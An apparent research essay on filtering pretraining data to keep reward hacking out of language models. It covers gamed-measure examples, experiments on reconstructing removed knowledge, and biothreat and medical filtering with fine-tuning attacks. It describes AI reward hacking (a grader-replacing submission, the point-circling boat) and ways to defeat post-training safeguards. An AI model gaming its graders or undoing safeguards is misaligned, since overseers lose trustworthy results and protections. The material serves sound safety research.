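So far the teacher has only neglected part of her job, and her pupils really have learned more of the basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers shortcuts, because some measurements respond to things the employer doesn't want. Their example is manipulating accounting figures. In a footnote they mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

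### Official statistics and school tests

Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from research on evaluating government programmes, is that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more the number will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

These laws often come with vivid examples. In a stock example from Soviet planning, a nail factory makes only its largest nails when its target is total weight, and only its smallest when its target is the number of nails. In the United States, some police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed. These confessions raised the share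 of solved crimes, though the police had caught no one else.

Around 1970, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores went up. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, so they had done what the contract asked.

A filter aimed at these stories would remove writing about schools, policing and economic planning. It would still have to detect the same story in, for example, a parent's complaint that their child spent a term on practice papers.

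### Games and artificial evolution

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and many of them use glitches, which are errors in the game's code. In *Super Mario 64*, one staircase goes on forever unless the player has 70 stars, but a player without them can get past it by repeatedly long-jumping backwards up the stairs to gain enough speed. Players publish detailed instructions for tricks like this.

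Speedrunning guides are the richest source of shortcuts in the inventory, and like hacks in coding tasks, they involve software. The gap between what is measured and what is intended is less clear here, because a speedrunner wants a fast time and the glitch helps achieve it. Many speedrunning communities keep separate rankings for runs with and without major glitches. A reader learns how to exploit a program and that people may agree on when it is fair to do so.

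The boat that circled for points is much closer to reward hacking in language models. A real RL agent steered it, and any full account describes the agent's pursuit of reward, the gap between that reward and the intended goal, and the shortcut the agent took. Such an account leaves out only that a language model may be in the same position.

A related group of stories comes from artificial evolution. A program makes random changes to a set of designs, scores the results with a formula called a fitness function, and copies the designs that score best. For a robot with legs, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about surprising results, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted.

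In one group of anecdotes, researchers learn that they misspecified the fitness function and asked for something other than what they intended. Lehman and colleagues compare these results to stories about a genie who grants a request to the letter but in an unexpected way. In a second group, evolution exploits previously unknown bugs in software or hardware. The remaining anecdotes are about solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled those in nature. A filter that deleted the whole document would remove these anecdotes as well.

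In artificial evolution, variants with high scores leave more copies, and none of them has to try to raise its score. The anecdotes therefore contain gaps and shortcuts without an agent that knows about either. Similarly, RL can strengthen a hack that a model first produces by accident.

This genre may be easier to filter than the others. According to Lehman and colleagues, most of these stories had spread only by word of mouth, because researchers tended to see the incidents as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave them out of their publications. A good share of the written versions might therefore be in a small number of papers and the articles that discuss them.

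### Addiction and brain stimulation

In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats repeatedly pressed a lever that sent current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains. Introductory psychology courses often cover these experiments together with addiction, in which a drug acts on the same brain circuits.

The usual explanation of gaming a reward refers to evolution. Animals can't directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to like certain tastes that roughly track it. Taste is a signal whose purpose is to lead them to nutrition. Sweets provide the taste with little of the nutrition, and an electrode in the brain can produce the signal without any food.

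The rat's lever is the closest of these cases to overwriting a test function, because the rat produces the reward signal directly. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's footnote still needed her pupils to write down the right answers. A developer who filtered out accounts of the rat would also lose basic material on motivation and addiction.

### Is the idea too widespread to remove?

In a postscript to his article, Kerr writes that most readers already knew its principles and acted on them outside work. His example is a parent who tells a daughter, as she is about to cut her birthday cake, that her brother will choose the first piece.

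This evidence is about people, who can learn the principle from sharing cakes, while a model has only text. But people write a great deal about family life. The cake story is also hard to filter because it never mentions gaming, though its rule makes sense only to someone who realises that the daughter might otherwise cut herself a bigger piece. No reasonable definition of reward hacking would cover the story, yet it conveys pursuit and gap, and hints at the shortcut.

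For these three parts, the claim that the idea is too widespread to remove seems right. The claim is based on the range of genres in which the idea appears, not on phrase counts from an open corpus, so we can't use it to estimate how many documents a filter would have to delete. Counting phrases such as "Goodhart's law" or "teaching to the test" would help, but it would miss every document that expresses the idea without those phrases, including the cake story.

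However, a model can know that salespeople chase commission without this having much effect on how it writes code. Most of the genres describe people in offices, schools and police stations, and removing the few that describe AI systems might still make hacking come up less readily. That would have to be tested, because a list of genres can't show how removing some of them would affect a model.

### Is self-knowledge easier to filter?

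Self-knowledge is much more concentrated. Information about how developers train language models appears mainly in machine-learning papers, developers' reports on their models, AI safety forums, technology journalism and the source code of programs for RL training. Kerr's article and a book on addiction contain none of it. The texts that do contain it also tend to share a vocabulary, because it is hard to explain how a grader scores a chatbot's answers without words such as "model", "training" and "reward". In this respect the topic is more like virology than like stories about gamed targets, so a blocklist followed by a classifier should work better on it than on those stories.

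A filter still might not remove the idea completely. The essential fact, for example that companies train chatbots by rewarding good answers, fits in one sentence, and a newspaper may mention it in passing in an article about something else. Token filtering would handle such mentions better than document filtering.

To know that it learns from rewards, a model has to know both that it is a language model and that language models learn from rewards. Developers deliberately teach the first fact in post-training, so a filter can at best keep the second from the model. If the model learns it anyway, the RL textbooks left in the corpus describe how an agent in that position behaves. To keep the model from making that connection, the developer would have to remove the textbooks as well or stop telling the model what it is.

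Developers may also be unwilling to remove all of this material. Many want their models to help with machine-learning research, which includes writing and debugging RL programs. And removing it would do little to stop habits such as skipping difficult tests.

### What would a model lose without all these genres?

If a developer removed every genre in the inventory anyway, the model would give poor advice on bonus schemes, exam policy or hospital targets. Its answers might not account for the fact that recorded crime can fall because the police change how they record it. It would have difficulty explaining why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word but gives a staff reporter a fixed wage, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory helps to explain. Its answers would also be less informed about addiction, artificial evolution and the ways users break software.

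The same texts contain many of the remedies for gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing. Kerr mentions telling a neighbour's boy that he will get five dollars for cutting the lawn once the work has been inspected. Lehman and colleagues hope that their anecdotes will help other researchers overcome such problems.

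AI developers have a direct use for a model that knows how rewards are gamed, apart from any value the concept may have in later safety training. Developers have to write graders for RL and check them for loopholes, and they increasingly use language models for this kind of programming. A model that had never read about people gaming a measure would be badly prepared to notice that a submission can replace the function that checks it.

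## Can a model rebuild an idea that its training text never states?

If a developer filters out explicit accounts of reward hacking but keeps writing about pay schemes, exams and video games, most parts of the idea stay in the corpus. The filter then works only if the model doesn't put those parts together. Nobody appears to have tested this for reward hacking. Researchers have run similar tests with cities, arithmetic and English grammar, and models often rebuilt the missing piece when it was simple.

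### Working out a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) starts from the proposal to censor dangerous facts. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a fact, hints may remain in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could piece these hints together, an ability they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. Unlike simpler out-of-context reasoning, it requires the model to combine many training documents that each give only a little evidence about the hidden information.

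In their main example, the researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on 25,225 short exchanges, each giving the distance or compass direction between a renamed city and a known one. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. A circle of places is that far from Sydney, so no single exchange identifies the city, but several together do.

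The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the renamed one, because a nearby city would have revealed the answer. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

After this training, they asked questions of a kind the exchanges had never contained, such as what City 50337 is or what people commonly eat there. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When picking a typical food from a list whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they put an average of 57% probability on the right one.

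A model might work out the city only when it reads the question, by recalling memorised distances. To check, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been trained on them. That model essentially failed the city task, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the city during training.

The other four tasks used numbers:

| What the model had to work out | What each training example contained | Result with GPT-3.5 |
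|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | One or more flips | Low accuracy overall, but the researchers could tell models trained on a 70% coin from those trained on an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases |
| A function such as x + 14 | One input and its output, under a random name | Models wrote correct definitions for most simple functions but struggled with some that both multiply and add |
| Which two functions produce the outputs, with no names given | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Models predicted outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which functions they were |
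| Variables that are each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | Models put 80% probability on the right values |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Even so, the researchers concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to rebuild an unstated idea in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

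The successes also relied on ideas the model had already learned, and newer models don't remove this limitation. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris and only needed to learn that "City 50337" was another name for it. It had also learned addition, even if x + 883 was an unusual case. A model trained on a filtered corpus might have no such idea to start from.

Whether the city task is a good guide to reward hacking depends on what the filter removes. If it removes accounts of AI systems gaming rewards but keeps Kerr's article on pay, the model can still read about people gaming rewards, and only has to recognise that a program with a grader is in a similar position. That would resemble the city task. If the filter also removes the stories about people, the model has to construct the idea itself, and the city task is a poor guide to whether it could.

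### From a description to a case

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied how models apply a known idea to a new case. Abduction is inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as seeing a wet lawn and concluding that it rained. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

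The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, up from 49% with no earlier replies. It failed to identify itself as Albatross, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of vowels than without them. GPT-4o mini did not work out any of the names.

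A second experiment is closer to what would worry a developer using RL. The researchers trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions reached a 50% share after four rounds, while a copy without that earlier training needed all seven. So a description of a behaviour can make the behaviour easier to train, although the researchers used supervised training rather than RL and tried only one behaviour.

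The training data in these experiments stated the descriptions outright, so the results can't show that a model rebuilds an idea that its training text never states. They are more relevant to what a model might do with an idea it already has. Imran and colleagues left open whether descriptions of badly specified rewards could make reward hacking easier in the same way. Jose and Stastny's later experiment suggests that they can, because documents about reward hacking gave models a head start in RL.

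### Removing a piece of grammar

Experiments on grammar come closer to what a filter does, because the researchers removed text before training models from scratch. For *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues took about three million sentences from English Wikipedia and wrote 15 filters, each of which removed sentences containing a particular construction. They cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences so that the amount of text couldn't explain a difference. They trained 160 small models, half of them transformers (the design behind today's language models) and half LSTMs (an older design).

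One filter targeted sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", in which the verb has to agree with "sketch" rather than the nearer noun "lights". The filter removed every sentence whose subject has a phrase like "of lights" attached, which was 18.5% of the corpus. The remaining sentences still showed that verbs agree with their subjects and that phrases like "of lights" can attach to nouns elsewhere in a sentence. A model that learned both could work out which noun the verb agrees with in the removed sentences.

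The researchers tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "doesn't" and "don't" in the example. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Across the constructions that the filters had removed, accuracy was on average 4.6 percentage points lower for transformers and 5.4 points lower for LSTMs than for the same kinds of model trained on unfiltered text. Some losses were larger than average. On the "sketch of lights" test, transformers fell from 82% to 74%, and LSTMs fell from 81% to 58%.

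These small average losses are impressive, but some of the tests were easier than they sound. The filter for passive sentences removed only passives of the verbs that appear in the test. A model that had never read "is insulted by" had still read thousands of other passives, so it only needed to extend the pattern to another verb. A similar filter for reward hacking would remove descriptions of a few named hacks and leave the rest.

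Some losses were also small because the models scored poorly even without filtering. When other researchers retrained the transformers on unfiltered text, the models scored 31% on a test about questions such as "Should I ever join?", well below chance.

### Which sentences did the work?

Those researchers were Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, who wanted to find the permitted sentences from which models learn a missing construction. They gave every training sentence a score

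r = qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg)

where g is the direction in which the sentence pushes the model's parameters during training, and q is the same for the model's errors on the grammar test. B adjusts for how sensitive the model's overall training error is to different changes. A sentence scores high if learning from it also improves the grammatical judgement. The denominator keeps a sentence from scoring high just because it changes the model a lot.

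For each of the 15 constructions, the researchers removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that Patil and colleagues' filter would have left in the corpus, about 2.5% of the total, and trained a new model. Its accuracy on the construction fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 points and was largest for constructions that the models had barely learned.

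The high-scoring sentences tended to share some of the structure of the missing construction. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". A permitted sentence that helped was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of pronoun referring back to a subject but no clause in between. Sharing words with the test sentence mattered much less.

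Five constructions were common enough that the researchers could try removing 60,000 sentences containing them. This did less damage than removing the high-scoring permitted sentences, so deleting explicit statements of an idea might matter less than deleting the text that supports it.

This also suggests that a developer could strengthen a filter by scoring the permitted documents and removing those that most help a model rebuild the idea. In the grammar experiments, this removal was fairly precise: taking out the sentences behind one construction lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. But the models had 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and checking the method took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. The method also needs a good test of whether a model has learned the target idea, which doesn't yet exist for reward hacking.

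Dai and colleagues did not check their high-scoring sentences by hand. Some may contain the construction in a form that the filter missed. If so, part of the apparent reconstruction is paraphrase leakage.

### When grammar doesn't come back

Results from another grammar study are less encouraging. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct evidence, which shows a pattern itself, from indirect evidence, from which the learner must infer the pattern. According to Dai and colleagues, this study found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence, and three further studies found constructions on which such generalisation failed.

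Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four patterns that linguists have long thought too rare in speech for children to learn from examples alone. They trained models on amounts of text comparable to what a young child hears, removed the direct examples, and then trained others with the examples put back at their natural rate. The transformers trained on 50 million words scored as follows, with guessing again at 50%:

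| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version | Examples removed | Examples restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 65.1% | 62.1% |
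| When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Each row gives one example from a larger category. Models trained without direct examples beat guessing in all four categories, but only barely in the category with the question about the man and the book. Restoring the examples had no consistent effect. The score on "wanna" was worse with them restored, possibly because the filter had removed many ordinary questions, leaving those with "wanna" as a larger share of what remained.

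The failure on the harder question doesn't offer a developer much reassurance, since models trained with the examples failed too. The examples made up only about 0.2% of sentences for that pattern, so removing them changed little. GPT-2, trained on far more text of a different kind without this filter, scored 78.7% on the same category.

### An erased horse

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 methods for making a finished image generator forget a concept such as "horse". With some methods, the model no longer drew a horse when asked for one, but still drew one when the prompt mentioned a jockey at a racetrack. Stronger methods mostly prevented this but damaged related concepts, so a model that had forgotten horses also had trouble drawing donkeys.

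The researchers argue that this trade-off is unavoidable because related concepts share part of the model's internal activity. Under assumptions that they tested by experiment, they prove that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ is the average disturbance to other concepts, κ is the share of the target concept's activity that overlaps with theirs, and ε is the greatest chance that any prompt still produces the target. L measures how strongly changes in the activity affect the images. The researchers estimated κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. If L is the same for both and both are erased equally thoroughly, the lower limit on γ is three times as high for horses, though the actual γ can be well above it in either case.

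This is weaker evidence about filtering than the grammar experiments. The image models had trained on pictures of horses, and forgetting methods may hide what a model has learned without removing it, whereas a model trained on filtered data would never have learned it. Wang and colleagues' result is more useful as a warning that filtering could remove things a developer wants to keep, such as software testing, because reward hacking also shares much of its context with them.

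### Facts that models fail to join

Models can also be bad at combining facts from their training data. Suppose one training document says Ana works for a certain bakery, and another says the bakery is in Leeds. A model may be able to repeat both facts and still fail to say which city Ana works in. That question is called a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps. Imran and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, write that models can reason from one fact in their training data but struggle to chain several.

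GPT-3.5 showed a similar weakness on the functions task in *Connecting the Dots*. When it had to apply one learned function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even though the researchers had trained it on combinations of other functions. The models did much better on the question about food, which also took two steps, from the city to its country and from there to a dish. This is possibly because they had already learned the second step well in pretraining, whereas both functions were new.

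Another failure is the reversal curse, described by Berglund and colleagues in 2023, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" can fail to learn that B is A. Treutlein and colleagues found that their models could run functions backwards after training in only one direction. They suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the models already knew how to invert a function, while the reversal curse concerns arbitrary links between unfamiliar names. Reward hacking seems more like the functions, because it is a general pattern.

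These failures come from models from 2023 and 2024. In the work that Imran and colleagues review, larger models reasoned more accurately from their training data, so we shouldn't assume that current models still fail this way.

They also concern conclusions a model has to reach without writing anything down. A model that reasons in writing can recall one fact, write it down and combine it with the next. So even if a filtered model doesn't connect the parts of the idea during pretraining, it might still connect them while reasoning about a particular grader.

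### Is reconstruction inevitable?

The case against filtering often rests on an argument like this:

1. The parts of the idea are in permitted text.
2. Models can join evidence scattered across many documents.
3. The idea is simple.
4. Therefore, a model will rebuild it.

The claim that the training text contains the parts of the idea is well supported for all but one of them. Text about economics, school testing and games describes people pursuing a measure, the gap between that measure and the real goal, and shortcuts that exploit the gap. The exception is the model's knowledge about itself, because a filter might remove much of the text that supplies it.

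The city task shows that models can combine scattered evidence in at least some conditions. But that task provided 5,045 exchanges about each city, all similar in form and all using the same invented name for that city. In a pretraining corpus, the relevant documents are mixed with hundreds of millions of others and rarely share a label. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make the inference harder, though they say varied text could also help. The grammar experiments used ordinary text, but almost every sentence contains some evidence about grammar, which isn't true of reward hacking.

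It's harder to say whether reward hacking is a simple idea. It can be described briefly as getting the score without doing the job, but a short description doesn't guarantee that a model will find an idea easy to infer. GPT-3.5, for example, was poor at identifying pairs of functions such as "x − 1 or 3x" when the functions had no names. Reward hacking also involves what an agent pursues, what its designer wanted and how the two can differ. None of the experiments tested whether a model could infer a strategic idea like this.

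Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if training also favours joining the parts. It did in the city task, because a model that had worked out that City 50337 was Paris could predict the distances better. Text about people and incentives creates a similar pressure. A model that expects a salesperson to chase commission will be better at predicting how an article about sales continues. The pressure to apply the idea to AI systems is weaker if the filter has removed the articles in which AI systems behave this way.

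So if a filter leaves writing about business and schools in place, the model will very likely learn the general idea of gaming a measure. It may not even need to rebuild the idea, since Kerr's article practically states it. Whether the model would apply the idea to itself and its grader without help is much less certain. We also can't tell from the experiments what would happen if a developer removed the writing about people too.

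### How could a developer check?

To find out whether a filter had worked, a developer would need to test whether the model has the idea. Asking it to define reward hacking would be an unreliable test, because if the filter removed the phrase, a wrong answer might only mean that the model doesn't know the phrase. A model can also evidently use a pattern that it can't describe. In the task with two unnamed functions, models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the functions.

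The developer could instead ask the model to recognise a case. The model would read four short stories and say which of the others is most like the first. In the first, a boat circles for points and never finishes its race. In the second, a boat fails to finish because its engine breaks. In the third, a factory with a target for total weight makes only enormous nails, and in the fourth, a factory makes bad nails because its steel is poor. A model that goes by topic will choose the second story, and one that has the idea should choose the third.

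Prediction is a stricter test because the prompt doesn't have to include an example of gaming. The prompt could describe a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever it picks up dirt. The developer would compare the model's probabilities for two continuations, one in which the robot cleans the room and stops, and one in which it tips out its bin and starts again. Like the sentence pairs in the grammar tests, this comparison can be used before post-training, when a model can't yet answer questions reliably. A second version, in which the robot earns points for a clean floor at the end of the day, would show whether the model gives one continuation a higher probability regardless of how points are earned. The probability of tipping out the bin should be higher in the first version.

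To test whether the model applies the idea to itself, the developer could show it a coding task with a flawed grader and ask how its own submission could pass without solving the problem. This is a better test than watching whether the model cheats, which measures its propensity to cheat and could miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't use.

The last test is whether the model learns to hack unusually fast. The developer would train copies of the filtered model on a few examples of hacks and count how many examples they need before they hack on new tasks. Imran and colleagues' result, four rounds against seven, is an example of the difference to look for. This test could reveal an idea that the model can't describe. But a model that is good at programming might learn hacks quickly without already having the idea, so the developer should also measure how fast the model learns an unrelated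 programming habit.

All these results need comparison models, one trained on the unfiltered corpus and one on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. The tests may well give different results. A model that can't define reward hacking but matches the boat example to the enormous nails example still has the idea without the term for it. A model that predicts what salespeople will do, but not what the cleaning robot will do, applies the idea only to people.

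If the filtered model passes the robot test, the developer still won't know how it learned the idea. Scores like those of Dai and colleagues, if someone can make them work on a large model, could show which permitted documents contributed most to that success, and the developer could then read them. If those documents describe gamed rewards in other words, the cause is paraphrase leakage, and if they are ordinary explanations of scoring, robots and sales, the cause is reconstruction.

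## How well did filtering biothreat text hold up?

The experiments with cities and grammar tested whether models can rebuild one small piece of missing knowledge. Filtering out text about biological weapons removes a whole field of specialist facts, and researchers have tested what models know afterwards and how easily someone can teach them the missing facts. In the best-known work, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, EleutherAI trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, tested their biothreat proxy knowledge, and then tried to undo the filtering.

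The models have 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They are weak for their size. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half the questions on the biology test correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open model, scores 72% on the same test.

### Multiple choice and cloze

The test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing should score 25%, but a model can do much better without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When the researchers showed three other language models only the answer options, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868.

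They also used a second format, called cloze, which hides the options. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia. In the multiple-choice format, the model reads "Sydney", "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Perth" and chooses one. In the cloze format it reads only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation:

score = log P(answer | question) / length of the answer

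The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing the score by length keeps a long answer from losing because it has more words. The model can't compare the options or rule any out, so test-taking tricks help it less. The cloze version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the list of options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option.

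The results for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones were:

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter (classifier added in midtraining) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

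Filtering removed essentially all of the model's advantage over guessing on the cloze test, but the strong filter removed only about two fifths of it on the multiple-choice test. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge or used tricks that still worked after the easiest questions were removed. The cloze result also calls for caution because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, and a model could probably know a little about the subject and still score at chance, 25%.

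Filtering had little effect on general ability. To check whether the filtered models scored lower on the biology questions only because they were less used to multiple choice, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

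These scores are encouraging about paraphrase leakage, at least in biology. If the blocklist missed any plain-language accounts, the models learned too little from them to noticeably raise their cloze test scores. But the test requires precise facts, which plain-language accounts often leave out.

### Safeguards added after training

EleutherAI compared filtering with circuit breaking, which tries to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text and leave it unchanged on harmless text. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity during training to bring out unwanted answers.

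On ordinary questions, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, though circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more and filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on average when the prompt began with a string of characters optimised to draw out correct answers.

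Filtering and circuit breaking differed mainly when the researchers changed the models themselves. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download. A safeguard for such a model therefore needs tamper resistance, which means the model can undergo a lot of further training before the suppressed capability returns. Circuit breaking had very little tamper resistance and quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no specialized biology. The same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

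The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the papers behind the blocklist. They went through the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (parameter updates). Two of the four runs per model adjusted every parameter, and the other two trained only small add-on modules. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, and did so better than the models with circuit breaking. In the earlier studies of this kind that the researchers list, the longest attack was 3,000 steps, and existing safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

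The filtered models did worse against one form of tampering. The researchers altered a model's internal activity as it read the prompt, using 32 other questions to find alterations that led to correct answers. This raised multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but didn't work in the cloze format. They suspect the alterations taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to the prompts with 16 examples.

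To try to strengthen the filter, the researchers had a language model rewrite the removed papers with false biology and added these versions to midtraining. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several measures they made the filtered models score higher on the biology test. The researchers guess that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a filtered model's score can rise without the model learning the facts the filter removed, which makes all the fine-tuning results harder to interpret.

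### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. To measure this, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers in the removed collection. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

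Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. The filtered models could evidently read and reason about the material even though they had not learned it in pretraining. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking helped here, because it disrupts the processing of such text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when given the abstract.

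The researchers then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models on the removed papers and giving them the abstracts. No defence they tested withstood this, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

How much this matters depends on who uses the model and for what. The researchers point out that a person who can search for dangerous information doesn't need a model to repeat it. A developer that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit, because it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. But a model with a search tool can look up a missing fact when it needs it, so removing the fact from its training data protects much less.

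### Medical knowledge in larger and larger models

EleutherAI trained models of only one size, so its results can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested this when filtering medical text, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web pages.

They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If a filtered model took 7,000 GPU-hours to train and predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour, the slowdown is 7,000-fold. For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, while filtering documents caused one of about 30-fold.

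Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect at larger scales. When researchers plot a model's prediction error L against its training computation C, the error often falls roughly as

L = A·C⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants. Filtering made k smaller for medical text, so extra computation reduced the error more slowly. Call the smaller value k′. In the simplest case, where the filtered and unfiltered curves start from the same point and C counts computation relative to that point, the slowdown is

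C / C^(k′/k) = C^(1 − k′/k)

This gap grows with C whenever k′ is smaller than k, because an unfiltered model learns much more medicine from a larger training run, while a filtered model learns only a little more.

Prediction error may overstate the effect of token filtering, because the method changes which tokens the model learns to predict. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models medical exams. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two of them, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The models also answered health questions that people commonly search for, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. It judged the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

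The researchers report two more results that favour filtering. Token filtering was ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Models trained with medical tokens filtered out also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which answers the worry that a model needs to know a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

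The filter worked with imperfect labels, given a low enough threshold and enough computation. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers could improve on the weak labels they learned from. That would help a developer targeting a subject for which experts haven't compiled examples.

The 7,000-fold slowdown comes from comparing models at the end of pretraining on filtered data. Restoring the medical knowledge would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much training, because fine-tuning the model on medical text removes the cause of the slowdown.

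### Genome models and their neighbours

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on filters comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary language. Their developers often leave out data on certain viruses for safety. These models are smaller than leading language models and usually have open weights, so researchers can easily test whether the missing ability comes back.

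Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded a large class of viruses from its pretraining data. In two experiments, they fine-tuned it on all but one of the species in a related group, then measured its perplexity on the missing species (lower perplexity means better prediction). Within 50 steps, which took less than one GPU-hour, this perplexity had fallen to the level of harmless sequences from the model's pretraining data.

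The researchers didn't find this surprising, because species in the same group are very similar. But it matters for anyone designing a filter, because an attacker may be able to use similar data instead of the exact data the developer removed.

Fine-tuning on less similar data helped much less. The researchers repeated the experiment with an entire group missing and fine-tuned the model on other groups in the same family. In one case, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% but left it above the harmless level. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

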